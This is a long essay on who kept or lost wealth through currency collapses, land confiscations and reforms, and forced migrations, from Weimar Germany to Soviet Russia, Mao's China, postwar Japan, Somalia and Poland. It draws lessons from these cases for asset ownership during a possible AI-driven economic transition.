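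Banks were among the clearest losers because they held so many claims in marks. At 19 credit banks, capital adjusted for inflation fell by 54% between 1918 and 1923. Banks kept lending cheaply for years, partly because many directors didn't understand what inflation was doing to their banks.

German farmers had their fields raided in 1923, although they should have been the strongest group of all, since their mortgages had been wiped out and they owned the food everyone needed. By that autumn they were refusing marks for their produce, and city workers, whose pay could no longer buy food, took crops from the fields.

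### What courts, tenants and tax collectors took back

Germany's political order survived the collapse of its currency, so the government could still influence who kept the gains. Mortgages had amounted to 40 billion marks in 1913, about a sixth of German wealth, and inflation erased nearly all of that debt. A landlord who had owed 60 on a building worth 100 now seemed to own all of it. But the government controlled rents, and tenants lived almost for free during the hyperinflation, so the landlord lost nearly all the rental income along with the debt.

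Creditors later recovered part of their losses. On 28 November 1923, two weeks after the new currency appeared, Germany's supreme court ruled that a lender didn't have to accept worthless paper marks as full repayment of an old mortgage. The government, alarmed at what this might cost, tried to limit the claims by decree. Time reported terms that restored private mortgages and bonds to 10% of their original gold value, less a 2% tax, and suspended payment on the public debt indefinitely. After more than a year of argument, a law of 1925 set the figure for mortgages at 25%. If the debt of 60 in the balance-sheet example had been a mortgage, the saver would have got 15 back and the owner would have kept 85, compared with 60 and 40 originally and 0.6 and 99.4 after the inflation.

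Savers won this much by organising. Jones (1979), in *Inflation, Revaluation, and the Crisis of Middle-Class Politics*, gives the membership of five south German branches of the Savers' Association, which campaigned for revaluation. Pensioners made up 29.4%, civil servants 20%, and people with no profession, most of them widows and unemployed women, 14.8%. Farmers, who had mostly gained from the inflation, made up 1.4%. Jones also cites the historian Thomas Childers's research on the 1924 elections, in which the two liberal parties lost most heavily among pensioners, small investors and others on fixed incomes. Many of these voters went to the conservative nationalists. The National Socialists made large gains among them only after the depression began.

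People whose financial holdings had become almost worthless still had votes and access to the courts, and they used both to recover part of their losses. Neither would have helped much if the regime had fallen along with the currency.

In February 1924 the state introduced a tax on buildings, known in Prussia as the house interest tax, to take a share of the gains that property owners had made from inflation. *Zwangshypothek auf das deutsche Immobilieneigentum*, a 2013 article in *Immobilien & Finanzierung* by two Leipzig banking specialists, gives the rates. An owner who had been free of debt paid 15% of the building's prewar rent, while one whose debts had exceeded 60% of the building's value paid 40%, because a larger debt had meant a larger gain. Rent control prevented owners from passing the tax on to tenants.

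Suppose a house was worth 1,000 marks before the inflation and brought in 60 a year in rent. Its owner paid 4.5% interest on a mortgage of 650, or about 29 a year. After the inflation, the owner pays 24 a year in tax. If a quarter of the mortgage has been restored at 5% interest, the owner also pays the lender about 8 a year. The yearly total is about 32, slightly more than before, although the debt is much smaller. Most of that money now goes to the state instead of the lender.

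The house interest tax raised 850 million Reichsmarks in 1927, a fifth of all tax revenue, and was still bringing in money in 1943. Immobilien & Finanzierung reports that house prices fell by as much as 90% and that some owners put up signs offering their houses as gifts. The 2013 article warns readers against buying property out of fear of inflation, so these may be the most extreme cases. Part of the revenue paid for public housing. World Heritage Estates Berlin's *House interest tax* reports that left-wing parties in Berlin welcomed the tax because it helped to limit the growing gap between rich and poor.

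The owner of a mortgaged house therefore looked like a winner in late 1923, apart from the missing rent, but by 1927 it was much less clear that the owner had gained. Houses were easy to tax because they couldn't move and the land registers showed what each owner had owed. A government looking for the winners of an AI transition might find data centres and land similarly easy to tax.

### Dollars and gold

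Germans who held foreign currency avoided most of these losses. One hundred dollars were worth 420 marks before the war and 420 of the new marks after stabilisation, though American prices had risen in the meantime. A bank deposit of 420 old marks was by then worth less than a billionth of one new mark. For much of the inflation, a dollar also bought more in Germany than abroad, because the exchange rate fell faster than German prices rose. That advantage faded in the second half of 1922.

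By then the flight from the mark was under way, and a great deal of capital left the country, though nobody knows how much. Germany's creditors and its government argued about the amount for years because it affected how much the country could pay in reparations. Foreign currency was attractive partly because a tax office could find a house much more easily than an account in Amsterdam.

Foreign currency could be hard to spend on small purchases. Falltide's *The Plight of Starving Billionaires*, a blog review of Adam Fergusson's book *When Money Dies*, describes Americans in Berlin who couldn't change a five-dollar bill because nobody had enough marks. A gold watch fetched four sacks of potatoes, and a piano one sack of flour. These anecdotes suggest that gold kept its value over the whole inflation but bought surprisingly little food at the worst moment, when people with potatoes could set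 their own price. Evidence on how gold fared is generally thin, however.

Dollars worked as a refuge because the United States was not having the same crisis. If AI undermined one country's currency by shrinking its tax base, its citizens could again use another country's. Foreign currency would not help if governments or laboratories everywhere chose who could buy the important goods. Gold doesn't depend on an issuer, but it wouldn't help either if sellers of computing time required a licence instead of payment.

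### Banknotes without a state

After Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, people went on accepting the Somali shilling out of habit. Luther and White limit what they claim from this case because two regional governments later supported, or may have supported, the currency. They find that no authority backed it from January to May 1991 and again from January 1995 to August 1998. The second period lasted more than three and a half years, so the notes' survival can't be explained by people being slow to notice the lack of backing alone.

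Another explanation is that people hoped some future government would honour the notes. This hope had some basis. When Somalia was planning a new official currency, the economics blog Moneyness (2017) argued that the central bank should bear the cost of buying up even the forgeries. It is hard to tell from the outside whether people accepted the notes out of habit or hope, and both may have played a part.

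People making large transactions turned to dollars and other foreign currencies, and used shillings for change. Market traders, small businesses and the poor did most of their business in shillings, so they bore most of the loss as forgers drove down the notes' value. By the time an official replacement was being prepared, up to 98% of the notes were fake, according to a Financial Times report quoted in niepelt.ch's *Money without a Government*.

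In 1996 Mohammed Farah Aideed, who led one of Somalia's main armed factions, ordered about 165 billion forged shillings from a printer in Ottawa. If these were all 1,000-shilling notes and each bought 10 cents' worth of goods, the order was worth $16.5 million, minus printing and transport costs of a few cents a note. Businessmen in Mogadishu imported another 60 billion in 2001. The power to create money had passed to anyone who could order notes from a foreign printer and bring them ashore, which in practice favoured people who already had guns or capital.

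Ordinary Somalis did impose one limit by refusing any denomination that the old state had not issued before 1991, according to a summary of Luther's thesis by George Mason University (2012). Forgers therefore couldn't add zeros, as the German central bank had done. Each new note cost about as much to print as the last, so the shilling's value eventually levelled off.

### Barter in Russia

Russia in the 1990s had a government, a central bank and official banknotes, but much of its industry traded without using money. Barter rose from 5% of industrial sales in 1992 to nearly 55% in 1998, according to *Barter in Russia*. In early 1998, the political scientist David Woodruff put barter at 50 to 70% of exchange in industry and reported that at least a quarter of federal revenue in 1997 had not been paid in money (*The Russian Barter Debate*, 1998).

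Russia's problem was nearly the reverse of Germany's. Russia had tied the rouble to the dollar to stop an earlier inflation, and by the mid-1990s many firms had too little cash to pay the official prices. Sellers couldn't easily lower those prices because regulators set the price of electricity and the law forbade other firms to sell below their cost of production, which Russian accounting rules often overstated.

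Barter let companies give discounts that did not appear in their books. A power company might bill a steelworks for 100 roubles and accept steel that it could resell for only 60. Both sides recorded a payment of 100, although the steelworks had received a 40% discount. Woodruff calls the unit in such deals a "bartle", which counted as a rouble in the books but was worth less. In the same way, workers paid in goods took a pay cut, and a tax office that accepted goods granted a tax cut.

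Economists disagreed about why Russian firms bartered. Some thought barter kept inefficient firms alive or hid bribes. Others, including Woodruff, emphasised prices that couldn't fall. *Determinants of Barter in Russia* (Mumssen, Commander and colleagues, 2000), an International Monetary Fund paper based on a large survey of firms, linked barter to cash shortages and above all to unpaid bills. The last two explanations overlap, since a firm that can't lower its prices will soon have customers who don't pay.

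Suppliers that nobody could do without did well under barter. *Barter for Price Discrimination?* reports that the natural gas and electricity monopolies collected as little as 15 to 20% of their revenue in cash in 1996 and 1997. The rest came as coal, metal, machinery, promissory notes and jet fighters. A gas monopoly had enough customers and political connections to pass such things on, which a small firm would have lacked. People who depended on the federal budget did badly, because the government couldn't pay a teacher's salary or a bondholder's interest in coal.

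Russia may be the most relevant of these cases to an AI transition that lowers prices. If machines made most goods much cheaper while regulated prices, wages and old contracts stayed the same, firms would again have reasons to pay in kind and would use money less, even without inflation.

### How long the gap lasts and who fills it

None of these countries was ever completely without money. Germany came closest, in the last months of a hyperinflation that lasted about sixteen months. Barter spread in Russia for at least six years, but firms kept their books in roubles throughout. Somalia never stopped using money, even though it went more than 25 years without new official notes.

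In Germany the state itself issued the replacement. A decree of October 1923 created the Rentenmark, worth one trillion old marks, and a new bank began issuing it on 15 November. It was officially backed by a claim on the country's land and industry, which Brunnermeier and colleagues describe as fictitious because no holder could have exchanged notes for land. But the bank could issue only a limited amount of Rentenmarks and lend only a limited amount to the government, and the old central bank had to stop financing the state. The government also cut its staff by 25% in four months. The new money kept its value, though its success was far from certain in the first few months.

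A government that can tax and cut spending can replace a ruined currency quickly. Where the government can't, others supply money or substitutes for it. In Somalia, faction leaders, importers and regional governments did this. In Russia, large firms and provincial governments issued promissory notes, accepted goods as payment, or offset debts against each other. Before hyperinflation ended in Germany, a shoe factory paid its workers in bonds redeemable for shoes, and the workers used the bonds to buy bread.

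*Money Unmade* (Woodruff 1999) argues that Moscow lost control of its currency because it had failed to build the administration and political support that a national money requires, not because of habits left over from the Soviet Union. Abstracts in Woodruff's *Publications*, covering Russia and Argentina, report that private and regional substitutes for official money seldom become widely accepted. People take them to settle particular debts, and they are much less useful to anyone without such debts. Both governments recovered a surprising amount of power after their countries abandoned the policies that had kept official money scarce.

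The firms best placed to issue a substitute for money are those that many people already owe, as Russians owed the gas monopoly. A company selling access to AI could be in that position, and its credits for computing time might circulate among its customers. Landlords would be slower to accept the credits as rent, judging by the evidence from Russia and Argentina.

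## Land after revolutions and changes of regime

Landowners usually do well when a currency fails and badly when a regime falls. In 1924 a German estate could grow as much rye as before the war, and inflation had wiped out most of its mortgage. A Russian estate could still grow rye in 1918, but its owner no longer had a right to any of it. Wegren notes in the encyclopedia entry *Decree on Land* that the Bolsheviks issued two decrees immediately after seizing power, one that took Russia out of the First World War and one that confiscated the landed estates.

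Land is protected from inflation because its supply can't be increased the way a government can print money. However, owners can't take it abroad, so it is vulnerable to confiscation.

### Why new rulers start with land

A landowner who expects a revolution can send his gold abroad, but he cannot move his land. Officials can find it without his help, because neighbours know who owns it and anyone can estimate the harvest by looking at the fields. Land also goes on producing without its owner. Where tenants already worked the fields, a government could remove the landlord and lose few skills it needed.

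Dividing land can also win far more supporters than it makes enemies. *A Taste of Communists' Own Medicine* (Chiang, Fan and Hsu, 2025) reports that in Japan before the Second World War, the top 3% of landholders owned 29% of the land, while the bottom 75% held less than 34%. In *A Cross-National Analysis of Land Reform in Latin America*, a chapter of *Autocracy and Redistribution*, Albertus (2015) writes that rulers take land from owners outside their coalition to get rid of potential rivals. Taking the land also reassures the rulers' own supporters about whose side the rulers are on, even if those supporters get none of it.

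Owners of other assets often get better treatment, and Bates and Lien (1985) offer an explanation in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*. A government that needs revenue may do better by bargaining with taxpayers than by forcing them, so it gives them some say over policy in return for paying willingly. The easier it is for taxpayers to move their assets, the better the bargain they can get. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (2017) summarises their account of seventeenth-century England. Economic power was shifting from great landowners to wool producers, merchants and financiers. The crown could easily measure the landowners' crops, but the others' wealth was harder to count and tax, so monarchs who wanted a share of it had to listen to them.

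The 2017 essay models this argument as a game. Suppose an asset earns 100 a year and the ruler raises the tax on it from 20% to 50%. A merchant who could earn 60 after tax abroad will leave, because staying now brings in only 50. A landowner can't move a field and would earn nothing from it by leaving, so the landowner stays and pays as long as the tax leaves some income.

The merchant needs a year to move, so the ruler collects 50 once and nothing afterwards. Keeping the tax at 20% would have brought in 20 every year. If the ruler values next year's revenue at a fraction δ of this year's, the steady 20 is worth 20/(1 − δ) in total, which is at least as good as a single 50 when

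δ ≥ 1 − 20/50 = 0.6

A ruler who expects to stay in power will probably leave the merchant alone. A ruler fighting a civil war might have a δ of only 0.4. The steady 20 is then worth about 33, so the ruler takes the 50. Being able to move an asset is therefore much less useful in a revolution, unless the owner has already moved it.

The history behind this argument is open to dispute. In a summary of research on England, the Scholars Strategy Network points out that parliament took shape in the 1200s under a crown that taxed its elites heavily and made them supply the army and serve in office without pay. If parliament grew out of those obligations, English landowners gained political influence even though they couldn't threaten to leave. This weakens Bates and Lien's explanation of parliaments, but it hardly helps a landlord whose government wants to give the land to someone else.

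### Confiscation in Russia and China

The Second All-Russian Congress of Soviets' *Decree on the Land* (1917) abolished landlords' ownership without compensation and put their estates, livestock and buildings under local land committees and peasant councils. An attached mandate, compiled from 242 local ones, reserved the use of land for people who worked it with their own families. They couldn't hire labourers, and nobody could sell, lease or mortgage land. The decree exempted ordinary peasants' land from confiscation, and the mandate let households keep their plots and gardens. The state took oil, coal, ore and important forests, and the most advanced farms became model farms under state or community control. The Central Executive Committee's *Socializing the Land* (1918) ruled out any compensation to former owners, "open or secret".

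By Wegren's figures, about 150 million hectares of arable land, pasture and forest went to 25 million communal households, an average of 6 hectares each. Rendle's *The Problems of 'Becoming Soviet'* describes how nobles, besides losing their land, lost the vote in 1918 and became more likely to lose jobs, housing and rations. Many fled abroad.

Some landowners stayed on their estates for years after the revolution but still lost them within a decade. The Bobrinskois had owned land around Bogoroditsk, in Tula province, for centuries. They and their relatives, 24 people in all, gathered there after the revolution because food was plentiful and the local Bolsheviks were weak. Lev Bobrinskoi died in a Bolshevik prison in 1922, and the rest of the family had to leave the estate for flats in the town. *Soviet Power and Former Landowners in 1917—1927* (Nikitina, 2019) describes how the authorities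 in Tula and neighbouring Kaluga evicted the remaining former landlords between 1925 and 1927.

Chinese landlords had more warning, since the Communists had redistributed land in areas they controlled before they won the civil war. The obvious precaution was to sell fields or give them to relatives. Article 8 of the *Agrarian Reform Law of the PRC* (1950) cancelled every sale, mortgage or gift of land liable to confiscation if it was made after the Communists arrived. Peasants who had taken mortgages on such land could get compensation for heavy losses. These transfers were much easier to reverse than a sale of gold coins would have been, because everyone in a village knew who had owned which field the year before.

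The reform moved quickly, reaching 128 million peasants in newly controlled areas between June 1950 and May 1951, according to the CIA's *Chinese Land Reform Provides Peasants with Tools of Production*, a translated summary of official Chinese reports. *Land Reform and Collectivization (1950-1953)* reports that 300 million peasants eventually received 700 million mu (about 47 million hectares) and that about one million landlords were executed. Landlords' descendants sometimes did well later, but without the land their families had lost.

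The peasants who gained land didn't keep control of it for long, and over a dozen years their hold on it proved almost as weak as the landlords' had been. The Soviet government began forcing peasants into collective farms on a large scale in 1929, and China had collectivised most of its farming by the end of 1956.

### Compensation in Japan

Japanese landlords kept their votes and had a legal right to payment. Between 1947 and 1949 the government, under American occupation, bought all the rented land of absentee landlords. Resident landlords could generally keep about one hectare of rented land. The government bought 1.74 million hectares, according to *Japan's post-war agricultural land reform and subsequent agricultural land system*, by Japan's Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries. Chiang and colleagues report that about 38% of the country's farmland went to tenants and that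 the share of land under tenancy fell from 45.9% to 9.9%.

Ouchi's *The Japanese Land Reform* shows how little the payment for land was worth. Officials set land prices in the autumn of 1945, when the government price for 150 kg of rice was 150 yen. By 1950 the price of rice had passed 6,200 yen, about 41 times as much, but land prices had not changed. A tenant could then buy an average paddy field for about 5% of one year's harvest, compared with roughly two years' harvest in 1945. The government had offered tenants 24 years to pay, but they turned out not to need that long.

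The landlords had owned a real asset, and the compulsory purchase turned it into a claim to a fixed sum of money while prices were rising. Selling early and keeping the cash would not easily have protected them either. Japan's Ministry of Finance reports that in February 1946 the government froze bank deposits and made people exchange their banknotes for new ones.

According to Ouchi, millions of landlords who had lived entirely on rent lost their livelihood and their position in the village, and a few became destitute. Others still had forests, which the reform didn't touch, or money in other businesses. Quite a few took back some of their fields, legally or illegally, and farmed the land themselves. Landlords also sued the government, but the Supreme Court upheld the reform.

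Taiwan compensated landlords in a form that inflation could erode less easily. Taiwan Today reports that from 1953 landlords received 70% of the purchase price in bonds redeemable in rice or sweet potatoes, with 4% interest, and the other 30% in shares of government-owned industries. Because the bonds were redeemable in crops, their value rose with crop prices. But the government had set the purchase price far below the market price, and Chiang and colleagues add that it overvalued the bonds and shares, which ordinary holders found hard to sell.

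Chiang and colleagues also studied how receiving land affected people's politics. They compared 6,408 Japanese villages and cities, using elections before and after the reform. Where the share of households receiving land was 24.5 percentage points higher, the two main right-wing parties did about 1.5 points better in 1955 and the Socialists about 1.5 points worse. Survey evidence from Taiwan suggests that new owners wanted political stability. Gratitude is an unlikely explanation, because a Socialist prime minister governed during part of the reform. The effect on votes is small, but it fits the American aim of making farmers less receptive to communism.

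### Restitution in Eastern Europe

After 1989, new governments in Eastern Europe had to decide whether to return land that communist governments had taken about forty years earlier. Czechoslovakia mainly accepted claims for land taken after the Communists came to power in February 1948, which excluded most ethnic Germans, whose land the state had confiscated in 1945. It also capped claims at 150 hectares of farmland. Romania's first law, in 1991, limited claims to 10 hectares per family, and later laws raised the limit. Hungary gave former owners vouchers to bid for land, so they didn't necessarily get their old fields back. Albania largely ignored old titles and divided collective farms among the people who lived there.

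Germany returned much of what the East German state had taken after 1949, but not the roughly 3.3 million hectares confiscated under Soviet occupation between 1945 and 1949, much of it from estates of more than 100 hectares. Its constitutional court upheld this exclusion in 1991. Russia made private ownership of land legal again in December 1990, but the descendants of noble families such as the Bobrinskois did not get their estates back.

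Even a successful claim seldom restored a family's old position. Under Romania's first law, a family that had lost 40 hectares could recover 10. If four grandchildren shared the land, each had 2.5 hectares, enough for a large garden and some rent from a neighbouring farm. But the fields were still there to claim, and in many places so were the old registers and people who remembered the boundaries.

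| | Land involved | Compensation | Former owners afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Russia after 1917** | About 150 million hectares | None | Many fled; those who stayed lost their estates and votes |
| **China, 1950–53** | About 47 million hectares | None | About one million executed; landlords disappeared as a class |
| **Japan, 1947–49** | 1.74 million hectares | Fixed price, worth about 5% of a year's harvest by 1950 | Kept votes and some land; many lost their income and rank |
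| **Eastern Europe after 1989** | Varied; first limits of 10 hectares in Romania and 150 in Czechoslovakia | Land, vouchers or nothing | Some families regained land, but little influence |

These outcomes depended mainly on whether landowners had allies in power. The army occupying Japan did not need the landlords' support, and Taiwan's ruling party had recently arrived from the mainland and had few ties to landlords there. In the Philippines, landowners had enough influence over politicians to weaken both the reform laws and their enforcement. Albertus, in the book's *Introduction*, finds that the most redistributive land reforms happen under autocracy, and that democracy has quite often protected large landowners. A legislature can refuse to fund a reform and a court can strike it down, while an autocrat often faces neither obstacle. In Eastern Europe, the former owners had some political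 sympathy, but they were competing with the people who now farmed the land, and the choice of starting date could exclude a whole group of them.

### Which land an automated economy would want

If an AI transition involves no revolution, the first question about a piece of land is whether machines would make it more valuable. For most people, that land is under their house. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation, calls a cheap house "almost uniquely ill-suited" to benefiting from automation. Such a house plays no part in making computers, robots or energy, and it isn't a luxury the very rich would compete for. Most of its value comes from an ageing building or from being near other people.

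Trammell and Patel point out that the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. A house on a fifth of an acre has about one two-thousandth as much land. If solar farms and robot factories made bare land ten times as valuable, the owner of the pasture would gain nine times the price of the house, while the homeowner's land would gain less than half a percent of that price. Since property makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, many people would fall behind large landowners.

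The value of residential locations is harder to predict. Trammell and Patel expect being near other people to add less value, which is plausible if people no longer have to live near their jobs. But people with enough income might still compete for homes in central Tokyo. A dull commuter suburb with a fast train might do badly even if the city centre did well. The most beautiful beaches could become extremely expensive, as Trammell and Patel expect.

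If machines make food very cheap, farmland will need another use to gain much value. A sunny field near a transmission line might be worth more as a solar farm, but a remote field could go unsold for decades. Mineral rights look more promising, because chips, cables and power stations all need materials, and the owner of a deposit with no good substitute could charge a great deal. But in most countries the state owns many of the important minerals. In poorer countries, foreigners also own much of what is privately owned, including about half of South Africa's natural resources.

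Sites with power and a grid connection could gain soonest. Suppose a data centre earns 50 a year after running costs, and investors need 30 to make it worth building. If suitable sites are plentiful, new data centres will push earnings down towards 30, and the landowner will get almost nothing extra. If sites are scarce, earnings can stay at 50, and builders will offer up to 20 a year for the land. That 20 depends on the grid connection, so it could vanish if the utility built another line or builders generated their own power.

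Some people expect land to become the main scarce asset because, once machines can build more machines, labour and equipment will stop being scarce and a growing share of income will go to whatever nobody can reproduce. Trammell and Patel accept that this could happen eventually, if solar panels and robot factories fill the world. But natural resources now earn only about 5% of world income, and Trammell and Patel see few signs of that share rising. If output grew tenfold and the share stayed at 5%, owners of natural resources would be ten times richer on average, but no stronger relative to owners of everything else.

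The two views disagree more about timing than about the final outcome. Both the timing and the choice of parcel matter greatly to someone buying land now. A general shortage of land in fifty years would be little help to a homeowner in Kansas City who has to sell in ten.

### Taxing or taking the best sites

Even a landowner with the right parcel might not keep the gain. A government that was losing wage taxes would want to tax something else, and Trammell and Patel expect machines to be hard to tax because investment would move so quickly. If an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries started putting all new investment in the one with lower taxes, that country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade at a return of 5% a year, or within a year at a return of 100%.

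Land is an easier target for taxation. In the data centre example, the state could tax away the landowner's entire 20 a year and the builder would still build. But revenue is limited, because nobody wants to own land that costs more in tax than it earns. With natural resources at 5% of income, a tax on them couldn't raise more than that. Assessors would also have to separate the land's value from that of the buildings and cables on it.

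The state could also take a site outright, either for its own data centres or on behalf of an AI company. The Russian decree spared household gardens but reserved minerals and advanced farms for public use. A government that wanted sites for AI would likewise have little use for small houses, so the land with the best prospects might also be the most likely to be taken.

The same could happen to the company that builds on the site. Before construction it can make several countries compete for the project, but afterwards it has an expensive building that it can't move. Raymond Vernon, an economist who studied multinational companies, called this the obsolescing bargain. The company's best protection may be that its chips wear out or become outdated, so the government still needs it to keep investing.

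Courts and voters could prevent many land seizures. Albertus's research suggests that large landowners are safer in a democracy than under an autocrat, and homeowners are numerous enough to punish a government that threatened their houses. It is less clear whether homeowners would defend the owner of a copper mine or a field beside a substation, especially if taxes on such owners funded the homeowners' income.

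Courts also tend to protect an owner's right to compensation more firmly than the right to keep the land itself. Compensation normally comes in money, which is a serious weakness if money has become unreliable. For example, if officials allotted computing time by permit, an owner could receive the full market price for a site and still be unable to buy the influence it had given them. Payment in computing time or electricity would be safer, much as Taiwan's bonds were payable in rice. The owner would have the best chance of getting such terms while the builder was still choosing a site and needed a willing seller.

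## Skills and education after expropriation

Chinese landlords permanently lost their land in the early 1950s, yet their grandchildren now earn more than their neighbours. *Persistence Despite Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror, Yang, You and Zeng) attributes much of this recovery to skills and values that families taught at home. Skills therefore look safer than land when a regime falls, but they may be much less safe when the upheaval comes from machines that have the same skills.

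### Three generations in rural China

Alesina and colleagues used county gazetteers, local histories published in the 1990s, to measure land ownership before and after the land reform in 639 rural counties. They combined this with data from a national survey, the China Family Panel Studies, on the income, schooling and test scores of about 26,400 adults in rural counties, mostly as of 2010.

The survey also asked which class label officials had given each family around 1950. Alesina and colleagues define the old elite as people from "landlord" or "rich peasant" families, about 6% of the rural population. Children inherited the label from their fathers, and officials kept it in two separate files, so lying about it was nearly impossible. Sixty years later, all members reported the same label in 94% of households.

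Most of these families were well-off farmers, not aristocrats. Landlord households owned about 6 acres per person, six times as much as poor peasants, and often worked the land themselves. The reform cut the average county's Gini coefficient for land from 0.5 to 0.1, on a scale where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one holder owns everything. In about two-thirds of counties, landlords ended up with slightly less land than poor peasants.

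The Cultural Revolution, which Mao Zedong launched in 1966, targeted the old elite's education. The government shut almost all senior high schools and colleges for two years and most universities until 1972, and the few places left went largely to applicants with a favored class label. Members of the old elite born between 1930 and 1947 had been about 10 percentage points more likely than others their age to finish secondary school, but those born after 1955 were less likely than others their age to finish it.

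The table compares the elite's children and grandchildren with people of the same age in the same county whose families had not belonged to the elite.

| | Children (born 1940–65) | Grandchildren (born 1966–90) |
|---|---|---|
| **Income from work in 2010** | 18% lower | 16% higher |
| **Years of schooling** | No clear difference | 0.75 years more (11%) |
| **Maths test** | No difference | Better |
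| **Reading test** | Better | Better |

The children of expropriated families had kept some of their parents' skills. Their lead in reading was about what two extra years of school would normally produce, although the revolution had kept many of them out of school. But in 2010, more than thirty years after China began its market reforms, they were between 45 and 70 and still earned less than their neighbours. They had started work without diplomas, and the state had largely excluded them from state jobs. Skills can evidently survive in a family for decades without doing much to raise the earnings of the people who have them.

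The grandchildren do have higher incomes, but the survey covers only about 500 of them, so the margin of error puts their lead anywhere from roughly 2% to 31%. The schooling estimate is more precise.

The recovery is also modest compared with what the families lost. Their grandparents had owned six times as much land as poor peasants and could decide who rented it. A 16% higher wage doesn't give the grandchildren that kind of power over a village. They also haven't joined the new ruling group, since few of them belong to households with a Communist Party member. Those households earn 23% more than others, so the old families have regained most of an elite's income but not its political position.

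Alesina and colleagues estimate that someone in China whose grandparents were in the top tenth of earners has a 14.5% chance of being there too, compared with 10% if grandparents made no difference. Their figure for the United States is 14.1%. These estimates are extrapolated, either from income gaps or from two generations to three, so the ranking of countries isn't very reliable. But they suggest that inherited advantage is about as strong in China as in other countries, despite two revolutions aimed at abolishing it.

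### Ruling out hidden wealth

Alesina and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the grandchildren simply inherited gold that the land reform missed. The elite's children were more likely than their neighbours to go hungry in the famine of 1959 to 1961, which would be unlikely if their families had hidden wealth. By then, collectivisation had ended private ownership of any fields a family had kept, and rural governments never returned confiscated property. The grandchildren were also no more likely to have moved to richer places, and they received slightly less money from relatives elsewhere.

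Hidden wealth is therefore an unlikely explanation, at least in the countryside. The survey provides little evidence about the richest families of Shanghai, some of whom left for Hong Kong or Taiwan with part of their assets.

The evidence that skills and values explain the income gap is weaker than the evidence against hidden wealth. Grandchildren of the expropriated families agree more often that hard work decides who succeeds, and they work about 0.6 hours longer on weekdays, against an average of 5.9 hours. When Alesina and colleagues adjust for such values and attitudes, the income gap shrinks by 75%. They rightly advise caution about this result, because people who earn well may come to believe in hard work after it has raised their income. The researchers reply that teenagers from these families already hold the same belief before they have earned anything, which partly answers the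 objection. But a 10% longer working day could by itself produce more than half of the 16% income gap, without any extra skill.

The difference in attitudes is largest among grandchildren who live with their parents, and it nearly vanishes among those whose parents have died. This fits the idea that parents teach values through daily contact, and it counts against a purely genetic explanation. But living parents can also help their children in other ways, such as minding a baby or introducing them to an employer. The income gap is also wider where kinship clans are strong, which makes family connections a serious rival explanation.

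So the Chinese evidence establishes that something other than property got through. It is less good at establishing what.

### Poles who lost their homes after 1945

After the Second World War the Soviet Union took over Poland's eastern territories, known as Kresy, and Poland received German land in the west. By 1950 about 2.1 million Poles had been forced out of Kresy. Each family could bring up to two tons of belongings, including livestock, and had to leave its land and house. Most went to the western territories, from which the authorities had expelled the Germans.

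In *Forced Migration and Human Capital*, Becker, Grosfeld and colleagues (2020) added questions about ancestors to a large Polish household survey. Of about 28,300 respondents, some 3,200 had family from Kresy. This group had 0.97 more years of schooling than other Poles, and 0.82 more than people of the same sex and similar age in the same county. The national average was 11.9 years. They were also 8.8 percentage points more likely to have a degree, compared with a national rate of 20%.

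Poles make a good test because those who were displaced shared a language, a religion and a nationality with those who were not. People from Kresy do not seem to have been better educated to begin with. In 1921, 57.6% of Roman Catholics there could read, against 63.9% in central Poland. Becker and colleagues ran a second survey of about 4,000 people in the western territories, asking where each of their ancestors had lived in 1939, so that they could compare neighbours whose families came from opposite sides of the new Soviet border. The Allies had considered several lines for that border, so which side a village ended up on was partly luck. Among families from the disputed strip, Kresy ancestry was still associated with 0.94 more years of schooling.

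People from Kresy who were past school age when they moved had, if anything, slightly less education than other Poles, so these families weren't preserving an old advantage. The lead appears suddenly, at about 1.3 years of education, among those born in the 1930s, who were still children when they moved. Becker and colleagues conclude that losing everything changed what parents wanted to invest in. The descendants are less likely than other Poles to call material goods a condition of success, have higher hopes for their children's education, and own fewer of the things they could afford. A peasant's son or daughter from Kresy recalled in a memoir a "cult of knowledge, of skills, which can resist cataclysms".

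Kresy families' shift toward education raised their incomes because Polish employers kept paying more for educated workers. An additional year of school raised their incomes by about as much as it raised anyone else's, and they earned more mostly because they had more schooling.

### Educated prisoners in Soviet camps

In the Soviet case, unlike the Polish one, the state targeted people because they were educated. It called them "enemies of the people" and sent millions, including engineers, professors and prosperous peasants, to the labour camps of the Gulag. In *Enemies of the People*, Toews and Vézina (2025) studied what became of the places where they ended up.

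In the 2020 draft of *Enemies of the people*, Toews and Vézina used Soviet archive microfilms to find the share of "enemies" among prisoners in each of 88 camps in 1952, when the camps held about 1.7 million people. The share averaged 19% but varied enormously. Among "enemies" whose education records survive, 14.7% had been to university or an equivalent, compared with 0.6% in the 1939 census. Toews and Vézina then looked at firms operating in 2018 within 30 kilometres of a camp.

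Near camps that had held more "enemies", wages are now 22% higher, profits per employee are 14% higher, and light at night, a rough measure of economic activity, is 46% brighter, according to the final estimates reported in the American Economic Association's *The Gulags and the intelligentsia* (2025). The wage estimate was also 22% in the draft. The profit estimate is fragile because it changed so much between versions. The draft had put it at 65% for a camp whose share of enemies was 28 percentage points larger.

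The comparison is informative only if planners didn't send educated prisoners to places with better prospects. Toews and Vézina argue that the arrests served political ends, and they find that neither a camp's industry nor its geography predicts its share of "enemies". But the nine camps with the highest shares in 1952 were all among the interior ministry's numbered "special camps". Much of the result could therefore depend on a few places, and one rich mine among them might strongly affect it.

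Many prisoners stayed after their release because the authorities barred them from major cities, their homes were often gone, and managers offered money to those with technical skills. In the coal town of Vorkuta, former prisoners and their families made up a third of the population by the end of the 1950s. Former prisoners also seem to have passed their education on to later generations. FREE Policy Briefs' *Enemies of the People* (2021) reports that people who say their grandparents were political prisoners are better educated today.

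Vézina suggests that educated people raise the productivity of those who work with them. If so, much of the benefit of their education went to employers and neighbours. Vorkuta gained the skills of an engineer sent there, even though the engineer lost a career, a home and years of freedom.

### Why skills outlasted property

In all three countries the authorities could take people's property but not their skills, which parents could also teach to their children. That protection lasts only while the person is alive. Of the 3.8 million people whom Soviet courts and police convicted of counter-revolution between 1921 and 1953, about 643,000, or 17%, were executed. The draft by Toews and Vézina also cites research by Acemoglu and colleagues, who found that Russian cities did worse in the long run where the persecution and murder of middle-class Jews in the Second World War had been more severe.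 People in the Soviet Union were also often arrested because they were educated. Surveys of living descendants leave out families with no survivors.

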